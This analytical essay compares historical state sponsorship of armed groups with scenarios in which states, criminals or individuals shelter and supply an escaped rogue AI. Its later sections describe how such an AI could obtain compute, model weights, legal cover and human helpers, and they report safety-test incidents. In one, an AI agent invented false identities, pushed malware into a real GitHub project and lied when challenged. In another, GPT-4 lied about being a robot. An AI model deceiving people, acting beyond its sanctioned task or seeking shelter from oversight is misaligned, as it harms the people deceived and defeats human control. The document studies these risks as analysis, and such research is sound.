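The United States at first gave modest aid to the mujahideen, who were fighting Soviet troops and the communist government in Kabul. The CIA's first shipment, of old British rifles, left in December 1979. For years afterwards the agency bought mostly Soviet-type arms, which didn't reveal Washington's role when Soviet soldiers captured them. The aid then became much more sophisticated. According to Global Issues' *Anatomy of a Victory*, from 1985 the CIA supplied satellite data on Soviet targets, timers for tons of plastic explosive, long-range sniper rifles and wire-guided anti-tank missiles.

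The Stinger, a heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile fired from the shoulder, followed in 1986. Officials had resisted sending it because it was obviously American, so denial would be hopeless, because Moscow might retaliate against Pakistan, which the weapons passed through, and because the missiles might reach terrorists. These reasons closely match the model. The Los Angeles Times article *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s* reports that Senator Dennis DeConcini warned that an anti-American guerrilla could use one to turn an American aircraft into a "bright orange inferno".

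By 1986 the United States had been increasing its aid for six years without provoking a Soviet invasion of Pakistan, which probably made retaliation look less likely. The Los Angeles Times article *Terror Use of Afghan Rebel Missiles Feared* (1988) reports that the administration also decided under considerable pressure from Congress, a factor the model leaves out.

People still disagree about what the Stinger missiles achieved. By 1988, many believed that they had turned the war against the Soviet forces. In a post quoted by New Lines Magazine, the CIA has since credited them with enabling the guerrillas to destroy Mi-24D helicopter gunships. *Stinger missiles in Afghanistan*, a 1989 analysis by an American who had been involved in the war, rejects nearly all of this. It argues that Soviet air attacks were already declining before the Stingers came and did not decline any faster afterwards,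 and that the losses were too small to influence Moscow, which had already decided to leave.

The dates support the sceptics who doubt that Stinger missiles caused the Soviet withdrawal. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, publicly called the war a "bleeding wound" in February 1986 and said he wanted the troops home. The mujahideen first fired Stingers that September. However, the last Soviet soldiers did not leave until February 1989, so the missiles had more than two years to increase Soviet losses. They probably made flying more dangerous for Soviet pilots without causing the withdrawal. They weren't quite a leap in capability either, because the mujahideen already had older shoulder-fired missiles, although these worked badly.

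The problem of control appeared before the war ended. More than 1,000 Stingers may have reached the region by early 1988, but American officials believed that guerrillas inside Afghanistan held only 100 to 200. The rest could have been fired, stored in Pakistan or sold, and the United States depended on Pakistani intelligence and the rebels to find out which.

In 1993 the CIA began trying to buy back the Stinger missiles. Slate reports that the agency set aside $65 million, about twice what the first 1,000 had cost, and offered at least $100,000 for each, so the money could have bought at most 650. The offer drove up the black-market price, and the political scientist Alan Kuperman pointed out that sellers could use the money to buy other, cheaper anti-aircraft missiles. A former intelligence officer called the programme an abysmal failure. In 2001, as American helicopters prepared to enter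 Afghanistan, US intelligence estimated that the Taliban still had about 100 Stingers.

So far, nobody is known to have shot down a Western airliner with one of them. This suggests that m was lower than some critics feared in 1986, though it does not show that the critics were wrong, because a risk can be serious without coming true.

Syria's civil war offers a cleaner test of whether the risk of misuse affects what sponsors hold back. The United States gave selected rebel groups TOW guided anti-tank missiles but refused to give them shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, although government aircraft were among the worst threats they faced. The sponsor, the rebels and the enemy were the same in both decisions. The main difference was that a stolen anti-aircraft missile could bring down an airliner anywhere in the world, while a stolen TOW mostly endangers vehicles.

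### The Buk that went home

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. The Buk is a tracked launcher whose missiles can reach an airliner at cruising height, far above the range of a Stinger. Its crew fired from a field held by pro-Russian separatists, who had been losing men and positions to Ukrainian aircraft and had asked for better air defences.

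An international investigation led by the Netherlands traced the launcher to a Russian air-defence brigade from Kursk. The launcher had crossed into Ukraine shortly before the attack and was on its way back to Russia by the next night. Russia denies any involvement. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence for their part in obtaining and using the Buk. The court did not establish who had fired it, but thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft.

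Lending a weapon in this way gives a sponsor much more control than sending a crate of Stingers. The separatists couldn't sell the launcher or keep it for another war, and Russia would not have to buy it back. But Russia took it home only after the worst misuse had happened, and doing so did not keep the loan secret. Witnesses had photographed and filmed the launcher on the road, and investigators had recordings of the separatists' telephone calls.

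This may not have been a transfer, because the launcher was so complicated that a Russian crew probably operated it, in which case the separatists never really had it. The Dutch court also found that Russia had overall control of the separatists' self-declared republic from mid-May 2014. A sponsor can reduce the principal-agent problem by doing more of the fighting itself, but it gives up much of the distance that made using an armed group attractive.

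### Would a state give terrorists a nuclear weapon?

The best-known argument that no state would give terrorists a nuclear weapon is in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013). Lieber and Press reason that a leader who didn't care about retaliation could use the bomb directly and would not need to trust terrorists with it. Handing it over would make sense only for a leader who feared retaliation but expected to remain anonymous. They therefore focus on how often the people behind an attack stay unknown.

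There has never been a nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press studied non-nuclear ones. Their sample covered more than 18,000 attacks from 1998 to 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Investigators identified the group responsible in 40 per cent of attacks that killed up to four people, and in 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, the figure was 97 per cent, which *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press 2013) gives as 36 attacks out of 37.

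Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief by the same two scholars, argues that tracing a nuclear attack from the group to its sponsor would be easy. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and most terrorist groups have only one or two sponsors. A government would also give a nuclear bomb only to a group it had trusted for years, so Pakistan would not choose Hezbollah and Iran would not choose a Pakistani group. In 2013, Pakistan was the only sponsor with a bomb or enough material for one. Iran has since produced enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if it enriched the material further, but that still leaves only two suspects.

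The attribution rates are weaker evidence than they look. A sample of 37 attacks is consistent with a true rate as low as about 86 per cent. The rates also measure only how often investigators found the group, not a state behind it. Groups often claim their attacks, but a group protecting a nuclear sponsor presumably would not. Press partly answers this last point by noting that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before al-Qaeda claimed them.

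A handover would still be too risky despite these weaknesses. Even a 50 per cent chance of being identified would be far too high for a leader who expected retaliation to destroy his government.

A reader of their 2013 post raised a different objection, that intelligence services in Pakistan and Iran act partly on their own, so a government might blame a few expendable officers and hope for mercy. Press replied by imagining an adviser proposing this to Iran's supreme leader, and predicted that the adviser would be hanged. But he conceded that a rogue commander might get hold of a bomb if the Iranian government collapsed. In the report's terms that would be leakage, which the threat of retaliation can do little to deter.

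The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), accepts the conclusion but considers the handoff scenario far-fetched. It thinks terrorists would be more likely to steal highly enriched uranium and build a crude bomb, since the world's stock was about 1.39 million kilograms and some of it was poorly guarded. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who ran a nuclear smuggling network. Because of these risks, Levi, in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, looks for ways to make governments guard their material better as well as to stop them from giving it away.

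Leah also asks what determines which ordinary weapons a state will give such groups, a question Lieber and Press leave open. The model suggests their argument weakens quickly as weapons become less destructive. Nobody would destroy a government over a shipment of anti-tank missiles, so a sponsor can accept being caught.

### What sponsorship costs the group

The group also has reasons to be wary, because outside patrons usually want some control in return for their help and their priorities can change. Byman and colleagues give the example of SAIRI, an Iraqi Shia opposition movement that Iran sheltered and trained. During its war with Iraq in the 1980s, Iran pushed SAIRI into operations that were often ruinous. In 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War had weakened Saddam Hussein and Iraqi Shias had risen against him, Iran gave SAIRI only lukewarm support because it did not want to give the American-led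 coalition a pretext to stay.

A cut-off can destroy a group that relies on its sponsor. In the early 1970s Iran armed Kurdish rebels in Iraq, with American help, and Iranian artillery fought on their side. In March 1975 the Shah settled a border dispute with Iraq and withdrew the artillery and supplies. The revolt, which had lasted about a year, collapsed within weeks. The SDF suffered less severely in October 2019, when American troops left part of the Turkish border and Turkey invaded. A group can also lose its supplies when its sponsor is still willing to send them, as Hezbollah did when Syria's government fell.

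Sponsors also gain power over a group's politics because they can threaten to cut off support. Hamas lost much of its Iranian funding after it refused to back Assad.

Generous support can harm a group while it lasts. Byman and colleagues blame years of comfortable sanctuary in Lebanon for the Palestine Liberation Organization's poor performance against the Israeli army. Large sums of foreign money can encourage corruption and feuds, and foreign fighters can make a nationalist movement look less national.

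Groups and their sponsors therefore have reason to prefer different kinds of aid. A sponsor that wants obedience should prefer to send finished missiles, while a group that expects to lose its sponsor should prefer training and machine tools. Teaching Hamas and the Houthis to make weapons helped Iran get around the blockades, so the decision may be less generous than it seems.

Some groups refuse help or limit how much they take. Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham think strong groups do so partly to protect their legitimacy at home. This is hard to test because a group that turned down an offer and a group that never had one look the same in the data. Other groups look for supporters who ask for less, such as diasporas, though these can seldom supply guided missiles. Byman and colleagues consider diasporas safer than states because emigrants tend to follow a movement's lead and are less likely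 to stop paying suddenly.

A group that loses its foreign backers can still arm itself by capturing weapons, as Eritrean rebels did in their war for independence from Ethiopia. Cuba had trained some Eritrean fighters in the 1960s, but in 1977 the Soviet Union and Cuba sided with Ethiopia's new Marxist government and sent it large quantities of arms. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front made self-reliance a central principle and captured much of what it needed, including tanks and artillery at the battle of Afabet in 1988. It won the war in 1991, largely with weapons the Soviet Union had sent to Ethiopia, although it also depended on supply routes through Sudan.

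## Would a state or a group of people help a rogue AI, and with what?

The Eritrean rebels could arm themselves by capturing weapons because they already had fighters, land and a border with Sudan. A rogue AI population would start with none of these. It would be software on machines that somebody else owns and could switch off.

No state is publicly known to have sheltered a rogue AI, and no one has publicly documented a rogue AI population that could cover its own costs and would be looking for a host. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists of arguments about each side's incentives, the history of criminals who paid for protection, and recent tests of how well AI systems can get people to do things.

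### What a helper could supply

A rogue AI population might get its first computing power without help, by renting servers under a false name or breaking into them. But a cloud company can close an account, and the owner of a hacked machine can wipe it. A more secure base needs a building, and a large one is hard to hide because the local electricity company would notice how much power it uses. One server with eight of the chips that run large models draws about 10 kilowatts, so a thousand servers need 10 megawatts, not counting cooling.

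| Need | What private helpers could supply | What a state could add |
|---|---|---|
| A protected site for compute | A rented warehouse, or a hosting firm that ignores complaints | A guarded site that foreign police cannot enter |
| Electricity | Generators, or an ordinary contract for a small site | Tens of megawatts from the grid |
| Legal cover | A company, a bank account and a name on the lease | Refusal to investigate or extradite |
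| Chips | Small purchases, or smuggling | Bulk orders through state buying networks |
| Newer model weights | Downloaded open-weight models, or theft by an employee | The state's own models, or ones its spies have stolen |
| Hands in the physical world | People to install and repair machines or meet a supplier | Technicians, customs officers and soldiers |
| Deterrence of attack | Very little | The threat of military retaliation |

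Newer model weights may matter as much to a rogue AI population as chips do. AI companies keep producing better models, and defenders would use them. Training a competitive model from scratch takes the resources of a leading AI company, so a rogue population without help would have to rely on its original model or whatever it could download. A government with its own AI programme could help it keep up by supplying newer weights.

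### The argument about host states

A March 2026 report on AI agents that could run long cyberattacks without supervision is one of the few works to consider host states in any detail. It starts with the case where no state hosts the agents. Its researchers think rogue copies spread over many countries would be very hard to eliminate, because governments with competing interests would have to find every copy, encryption would hide the copies' messages, and the internet has no central point where anyone could block them all. Large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, have survived for years despite police action.

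The researchers think steady pressure from the authorities could keep a surviving population of rogue AIs small, much as it limits cybercrime. They call this outcome "roaches of the internet". The population could grow if a new method let AI systems learn far more efficiently, because it could then improve itself without a huge training budget. A government or corrupt official could also help it grow by protecting the computers it runs on, which police or bombs could otherwise reach.

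The researchers think a rogue AI would find shelter most easily in a weak state. It could offer money for a secure base, and it would not need the central government's agreement, since a deal with a militia, a criminal group or a local official might be enough. Its payments could then weaken the government further, until the AI held local power as a sort of "digital warlord".

A strong, hostile state could offer a rogue AI more, including technical equipment, procurement networks and military protection. It might want stolen intelligence or new technology in return. But the AI could be unreliable or turn on its host, and other countries might threaten the host to make it shut the AI down. The researchers therefore consider state support less likely, except perhaps from pariah states such as North Korea, which already uses cybercrime to help pay for its nuclear weapons.

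They call all of these scenarios "highly speculative" and set three conditions for success:

- The AI would need very strong skills in manipulation, negotiation and diplomacy, well beyond what it needs for hacking.
- It might have to impersonate people or find human partners, because governments would be extremely wary of an autonomous AI. It could, for example, pose as a criminal group that wanted a remote site for its computers.
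- It would need to resist attempts to take it over or copy it. China, Russia and the United States would probably rather seize control of such a system than make a risky deal with it.

An AI that meets the condition about disguise by deceiving its host would not have a sponsor in this report's sense, since a sponsor helps knowingly. Threats of retaliation can deter a host government only if it knows what it is sheltering, so a government that believes it is renting space to ordinary criminals would first have to be told the truth.

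The researchers' reasonable guess is that highly autonomous cyber agents will become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They extrapolated from measurements showing that the length of tasks AI systems could complete doubled every seven or eight months. More recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months, which would make the date earlier if the rest of the reasoning holds. However, the date applies to agents that people build and direct. The researchers don't expect early ones to sustain themselves after an escape, let alone negotiate with governments.

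### Renting shelter in Myanmar

The researchers' main comparison for weak states is the scam compounds of Myanmar, where criminals pay militias for protection. Many of the compounds are near the Thai border, in territory held by a Karen militia that was long allied with the army. Workers there, many of them trafficked, defraud people around the world by phone and online. The militia keeps the police away in return for far more money than it could otherwise earn.

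The compounds show that people will shelter a foreign criminal business for money even when its victims include citizens of powerful countries. They also rely on electricity, fuel and internet connections from outside. When Thailand cut these off to several areas across the border in February 2025, compounds turned to generators and to Starlink, the satellite internet service. In October SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres. A generator can keep a room of phones and laptops running, but thousands of AI servers would need far more fuel and much better cooling.

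A militia's protection also has limits. In Kokang, on Myanmar's border with China, powerful families ran compounds that defrauded many Chinese citizens. China lost patience, rebels captured the area's main town in January 2024, and in September 2025 a Chinese court sentenced 11 members of one of the families to death. If a rogue AI alarmed a great power bordering its hosts' territory, the hosts would probably face similar pressure.

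A state or group hosting a rogue AI might also steal its servers. A server with eight advanced chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, so a thousand such servers are worth hundreds of millions. A militia leader could seize and sell them, whereas a scam compound's phones are worth little without the people who use them.

### Which governments would take the risk?

North Korea has an obvious interest in money. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. But the theft also shows that North Korea already controls very capable hackers, so a rogue AI would have to offer something they couldn't do. North Korea is also a poor place to run AI models, because it is short of electricity, American export controls make advanced chips hard to get, and its few internet links run through China and Russia, either of which could cut them.

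China and Russia have better power supplies and more computers, but they also have more to lose. A government considering a rogue AI's offer would weigh the gain against the risks of retaliation and misuse, much as a sponsor of rebels does. The retaliation it expected would depend on how dangerous other governments thought the AI was. If they believed it could kill millions of people, hosting it would carry risks closer to those of giving terrorists a nuclear weapon than to those of supplying rifles.

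The host would risk far less if the AI looked like one more gang of online criminals. For years, Russia has tolerated ransomware groups, which lock up victims' data and demand payment, mostly while they attacked foreigners. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company they accused of renting servers to users of the LockBit ransomware. A rogue AI could hire such a company without any agreement with the Kremlin, and would benefit from a policy made for human criminals, at least until someone discovered that the customer was an AI. This seems a more plausible early form of shelter than a treaty with a dictator, although it would not give the AI newer model weights or military protection.

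### Could the host and the AI trust each other?

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from the study of war to conflict between AI systems and humanity. A government and the AI it sheltered would face many of the same difficulties.

In the model, two sides are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, side A wins everything with probability p, but the fighting destroys a share d of the prize. A fight is worth p × (1 − d) to A and (1 − p) × (1 − d) to B. If p is 50 per cent and d is 20 per cent, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4. Peace fails when the two sides disagree about who would win, or when they can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

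The trust problem is worst when one side is growing stronger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a host and an AI share the output of a data centre for two years. At the start, the host has a 90 per cent chance of seizing the site by force, but a seizure would permanently destroy a fifth of the site's value. If a year's full output is worth 1, fighting at once is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year to the host, or 1.44 over the two years.

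If the host waits, the AI grows and the host's chance of success falls to 20 per cent. The AI could then expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, from a fight, and would accept no less. That leaves the host at most 0.36 in the second year. Even if the AI gave up the entire output in the first year, the host's total would be only 1.36, so it does better by attacking immediately. An AI that could foresee this would have reason to attack first or stay away.

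A slower shift in power changes the result. If the host's chance of success fell only to 60 per cent, the AI could expect 0.32 from a fight in the second year, and cooperation could be worth up to 1.68 to the host. A deal might therefore last if the host could limit the AI's growth, for example by controlling its electricity or the number of chips. But that control would give the host an off switch, and Goldstein argues that bargains over off switches are unusually difficult because accepting one makes an AI weaker. An AI that had escaped people who could turn it off would have to give the host the same power.

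The host would also struggle to estimate its chances. Goldstein points out that scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of winning a conflict, that there is no record of conflicts of this kind, and that AI systems often behave unexpectedly in new situations. Both sides would also have reason to bluff. A government might think it was in the second example when it was in the first.

Human enemies often limit their wars because each has civilians, cities and land that the other could harm. Goldstein thinks AI systems may have nothing equivalent. An AI hosted by a state or group would be a partial exception, because the host could threaten to destroy the servers on its land. This gives the AI a reason to keep its promises but does little to make the host keep its own. The host could study the system, copy its weights, and then either evict it or run the copy as an ordinary tool.

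Trade may be the best answer to these problems. Goldstein suggests that AI systems and humans would have more reason to stay at peace if both gained from regular trade. An AI that earned its host money every month would be safer from that host than one with a single secret to sell, because seizing it would end the income. Sponsors and rebels manage distrust in a similar way when the sponsor delivers supplies a little at a time. Such an arrangement could last for a while without much trust on either side, but it would be weakest when the AI was about to become much more powerful.

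### People who help because they want to

Individual people could help without any of these negotiations, and some have already campaigned on a chatbot's behalf. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, whose warm manner had attracted devoted users, with GPT-5. So many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. When OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, users signed petitions and protested again, without success.

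Adele Lopez, a writer on the internet forum LessWrong, described cases from 2025 in which users posted manifestos for chatbot personas, started online communities around them and shared text meant to recreate a persona in another chatbot. The chatbots often encouraged this. Her examples came mostly from public posts, so they can't show how common the behaviour is or how many of the users were playing a game.

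Two older cases involved people with more to offer. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient and invited a lawyer to represent it. Google fired him. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, although its creator still supervised it.

None of these people helped a rogue AI, because the systems remained under the control of a company or an owner. Most of the help was also legal and public, and hiding servers from the police would take far more commitment than signing a petition. But a rogue AI would need very few helpers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If, purely for illustration, one in a million were willing to break the law for a chatbot, that would be 800 people. Most of them could offer little beyond money or a spare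 computer, but one employee with access to a company's newest model weights could be more useful than all the others combined.

### People who help for money

Someone who helps a rogue AI for money does not need to like AI and may not ask who the employer is. Christina Chapman, an American, kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that North Korean computer workers abroad would appear to be working in the United States. The scheme ran for about three years, involved more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

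Chapman's employers were human, but they managed her remotely and used stolen identities, as a rogue AI could. Her work included receiving computers, plugging them in and keeping them online, which is much of the physical work a rogue AI would need a person to do. A helper can also sign leases and open bank accounts, so that a site full of AI servers looks like an ordinary small business.

However, the operation was small. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home, which together would have had less computing power for a large AI model than a few specialised servers. A larger site would need more people, and each of them could talk to the police or steal the equipment. An AI could pay them well, but it couldn't easily punish them for cheating it without hiring others to do so.

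### People who don't know whom they are helping

An early example of a deceived helper comes from safety tests of GPT-4 in 2023. With the testers' help, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

A much more elaborate deception occurred in July 2026, during cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The agents were doing hacking exercises in simulated company networks, but they also had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Investigators reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 such actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos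 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, which lasted 34.5 hours, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the agent researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities. One account claimed to have checked the code and found nothing harmful, and another thanked the first for its independent review.

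iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent hid the malware inside what looked like an ordinary bug fix and sent the developers emails to press them into approving it. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, claimed to have corrected a mistake and substituted a new version of the malware. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. In a separate run, an agent posted its GitHub password publicly so that other agents doing the same test could use the account.

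AISI had made this behaviour easier by switching off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber requests. The law firm Pinsent Masons also reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI urged "caution and nuance", according to SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*. The agents were trying to finish an assigned exercise, not to escape or find shelter.

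It is less clear whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. In its recorded reasoning it wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", but it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic still called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in an assessment published in October. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

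The incident is good evidence that a current AI system can invent people, coordinate their stories and change its approach when challenged, without anyone telling it to, but weaker evidence that such a campaign would succeed. A human attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a program included in many Linux systems, and got a hidden back door into it in 2024 before an engineer noticed. The agent in AISI's test tried something similar in a day and a half, though a rogue AI with more time might be more patient.

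### How persuasive are AI systems?

The best evidence on both honest and dishonest persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional fundraisers.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses. Coaching only narrowed the gap.

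The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI pretending to be a person in a live chat would have to keep to the same limits, but matching some of the world's best debaters would still be more than enough to deceive many people. False claims also persuaded participants about as well as true ones.

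The experiment on donations is more relevant to recruiting helpers than the ones on opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

But nobody in the study was asked to help an AI, break a law or keep a secret. Giving a famous charity pennies from an unexpected bonus costs almost nothing, but sheltering a rogue AI could mean prison. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas most people can ignore a long message from a stranger.

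The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give. A single conversation might therefore be enough to get a password or a payment, but probably not to keep someone guarding servers for a year. However, an AI could talk to a helper every day, and the study did not test the effects of months of conversation.

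## Does the record of armed groups carry over to software?

Unlike a missile, model weights can be given away while the government keeps its own copy, and the recipient can make as many more copies as it likes. The comparison between armed groups and rogue AI is therefore weak for the software, but it may still hold for the chips, buildings and electricity that the software needs.

### What an outsider can't train

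Few organisations can train a leading AI model, just as few can build the guidance system of a ballistic missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which gave the states that controlled it influence over who could build nuclear weapons. It recommends that governments keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states in the same way.

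Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has estimated how many arithmetic operations went into training various models. The table converts three of its estimates into the time training would take at a site with a thousand servers of eight chips each. The conversion assumes each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the maximum for Nvidia's H100.

| Model | Released | Operations in training | Time on 8,000 chips |
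|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 8 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 years |

These times are minimums, because developers run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI also labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Even so, a rogue AI population with 8,000 chips could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 fairly easily, though it would have no reason to, since it could download the model. A run as large as Grok 4's would take it years. In this respect it would resemble a rebel group that wanted to build its own cruise missile.

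But the computing needed for a given result falls much faster than the amount of uranium in a bomb ever has. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, apparently with under a tenth of the computing.

A rogue AI might also find better methods itself. If it found one ten times as efficient, the five-year run would take six months. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems do AI research to produce better AI researchers. They think people would probably lose control of this loop if it ran at full speed. However, they are describing a project with a great power's resources, while a rogue population would have to test its ideas on whatever chips it had.

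The Islamic State's failure to build guided missiles on its own is only a partial guide to what rogue AI could do, because a better AI model might make the next one easier to design, while a better rocket didn't make the group's engineers more capable. A rogue AI population could outgrow its need for a sponsor if research ability is the main limit on progress, but it would probably keep needing one if chips are the main limit. Nobody has good evidence yet about which limit would matter more for such a population.

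### One delivery is enough

The IRA could not test-fire one of its ten anti-aircraft missiles without using it up, but a rogue AI with one copy of a model could try it out a million times and still have it. Syrian rebels who captured a depot got only the missiles inside, whereas someone who steals a company's model weights has the same model as the company, so a single theft would be as useful as a gift. Even if states turn out to be the main source of armed groups' advanced weapons, they need not be the main source of advanced models.

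However, a copied model file does nothing until someone runs it. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves little memory for running the model, so two servers would be better. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory needed but usually make the model's output somewhat worse.

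On these assumptions, a thousand servers could hold 500 to 1,000 copies of the model, each working on many tasks at once. If an attack destroyed 900 of the servers, the rogue population would lose nine-tenths of its capacity to work but none of its knowledge. The Houthis were in a similar but milder position after American and Israeli bombing. They had lost stored weapons but still knew how to make more.

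A host's protection might therefore matter more to a rogue AI than any model the host could give it. The closest parallel is groups that depended on a sponsor's territory or army, such as the Iraqi Kurds whom the Shah abandoned in 1975. A rogue AI that had stored its weights elsewhere would still have them if its host turned against it, but it could lose most of the machines that ran them.

### Would a government rather keep the copy?

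Iran needed Hezbollah because it could not reproduce thousands of Lebanese fighters who knew the ground. A government that got hold of a rogue AI's weights could run the system on its own computers, without giving it a protected site or anything else in return. This is a serious objection to the comparison, because it suggests that many governments offered a deal by a rogue AI would take the software instead.

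A government might still prefer hosting a rogue AI to copying it, for two reasons. One is deniability, which also attracts sponsors to rebel groups. The government could blame a cyberattack on an AI that nobody controls. The other is that a copy has the same aims as the original. Technicians could retrain it, but they might struggle to tell whether the retraining had worked, so the government could end up with the same unreliable partner inside its own network. A cautious government might want neither arrangement. Copying looks like the better choice for a government that is confident in its technicians, and that would make true sponsorship of a rogue AI rarer than sponsorship of rebels.

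### A free supply that no rebel group had

The biggest difference is probably the existence of open-weight models, which let a group without a state sponsor download a model close to the best of several months earlier. Rebels without a sponsor waited decades for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The lag is longer for some skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cyber tests. In a September test of reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

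AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers earlier models, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's general measure of the lag grew by a month, but the two results don't directly conflict, because the tests are different and each estimate depends on a few releases.

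A four-month gap can also make open models sound closer to the best than they are. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open model at its release, but was still well below the strongest closed American models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model kept pace with Opus 4.6, a leading closed model, up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

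Even so, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider the free, open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

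A rogue AI would not need a state's help to get models like these, though it would need expensive hardware to run the largest. Capable models are also becoming easier to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best AI systems from no more than a year earlier.

### How long would a secret model stay ahead?

If a government gives a rogue AI the world's best closed model but nothing afterwards, and open models catch up in four months, the gift is then no more useful than a model anyone can download for free.

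The gift's advantage may last longer than four months. Epoch AI's figure measures how long ago closed models were at the level open models have reached now, and open models may take longer than that to match today's best closed models. The average gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If open models take as long as OpenAI did to gain eight points, the advantage would last about eight months.

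Scores for the open models Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 suggest a figure in between. K2.5 scored 148.2 in late January 2026 and K2.6 scored 151.6 in late April, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, gaining eight points would take six or seven months. But each score is uncertain by several points, and two releases from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found the same problem with a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on it, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, the best closed model was already at 60.

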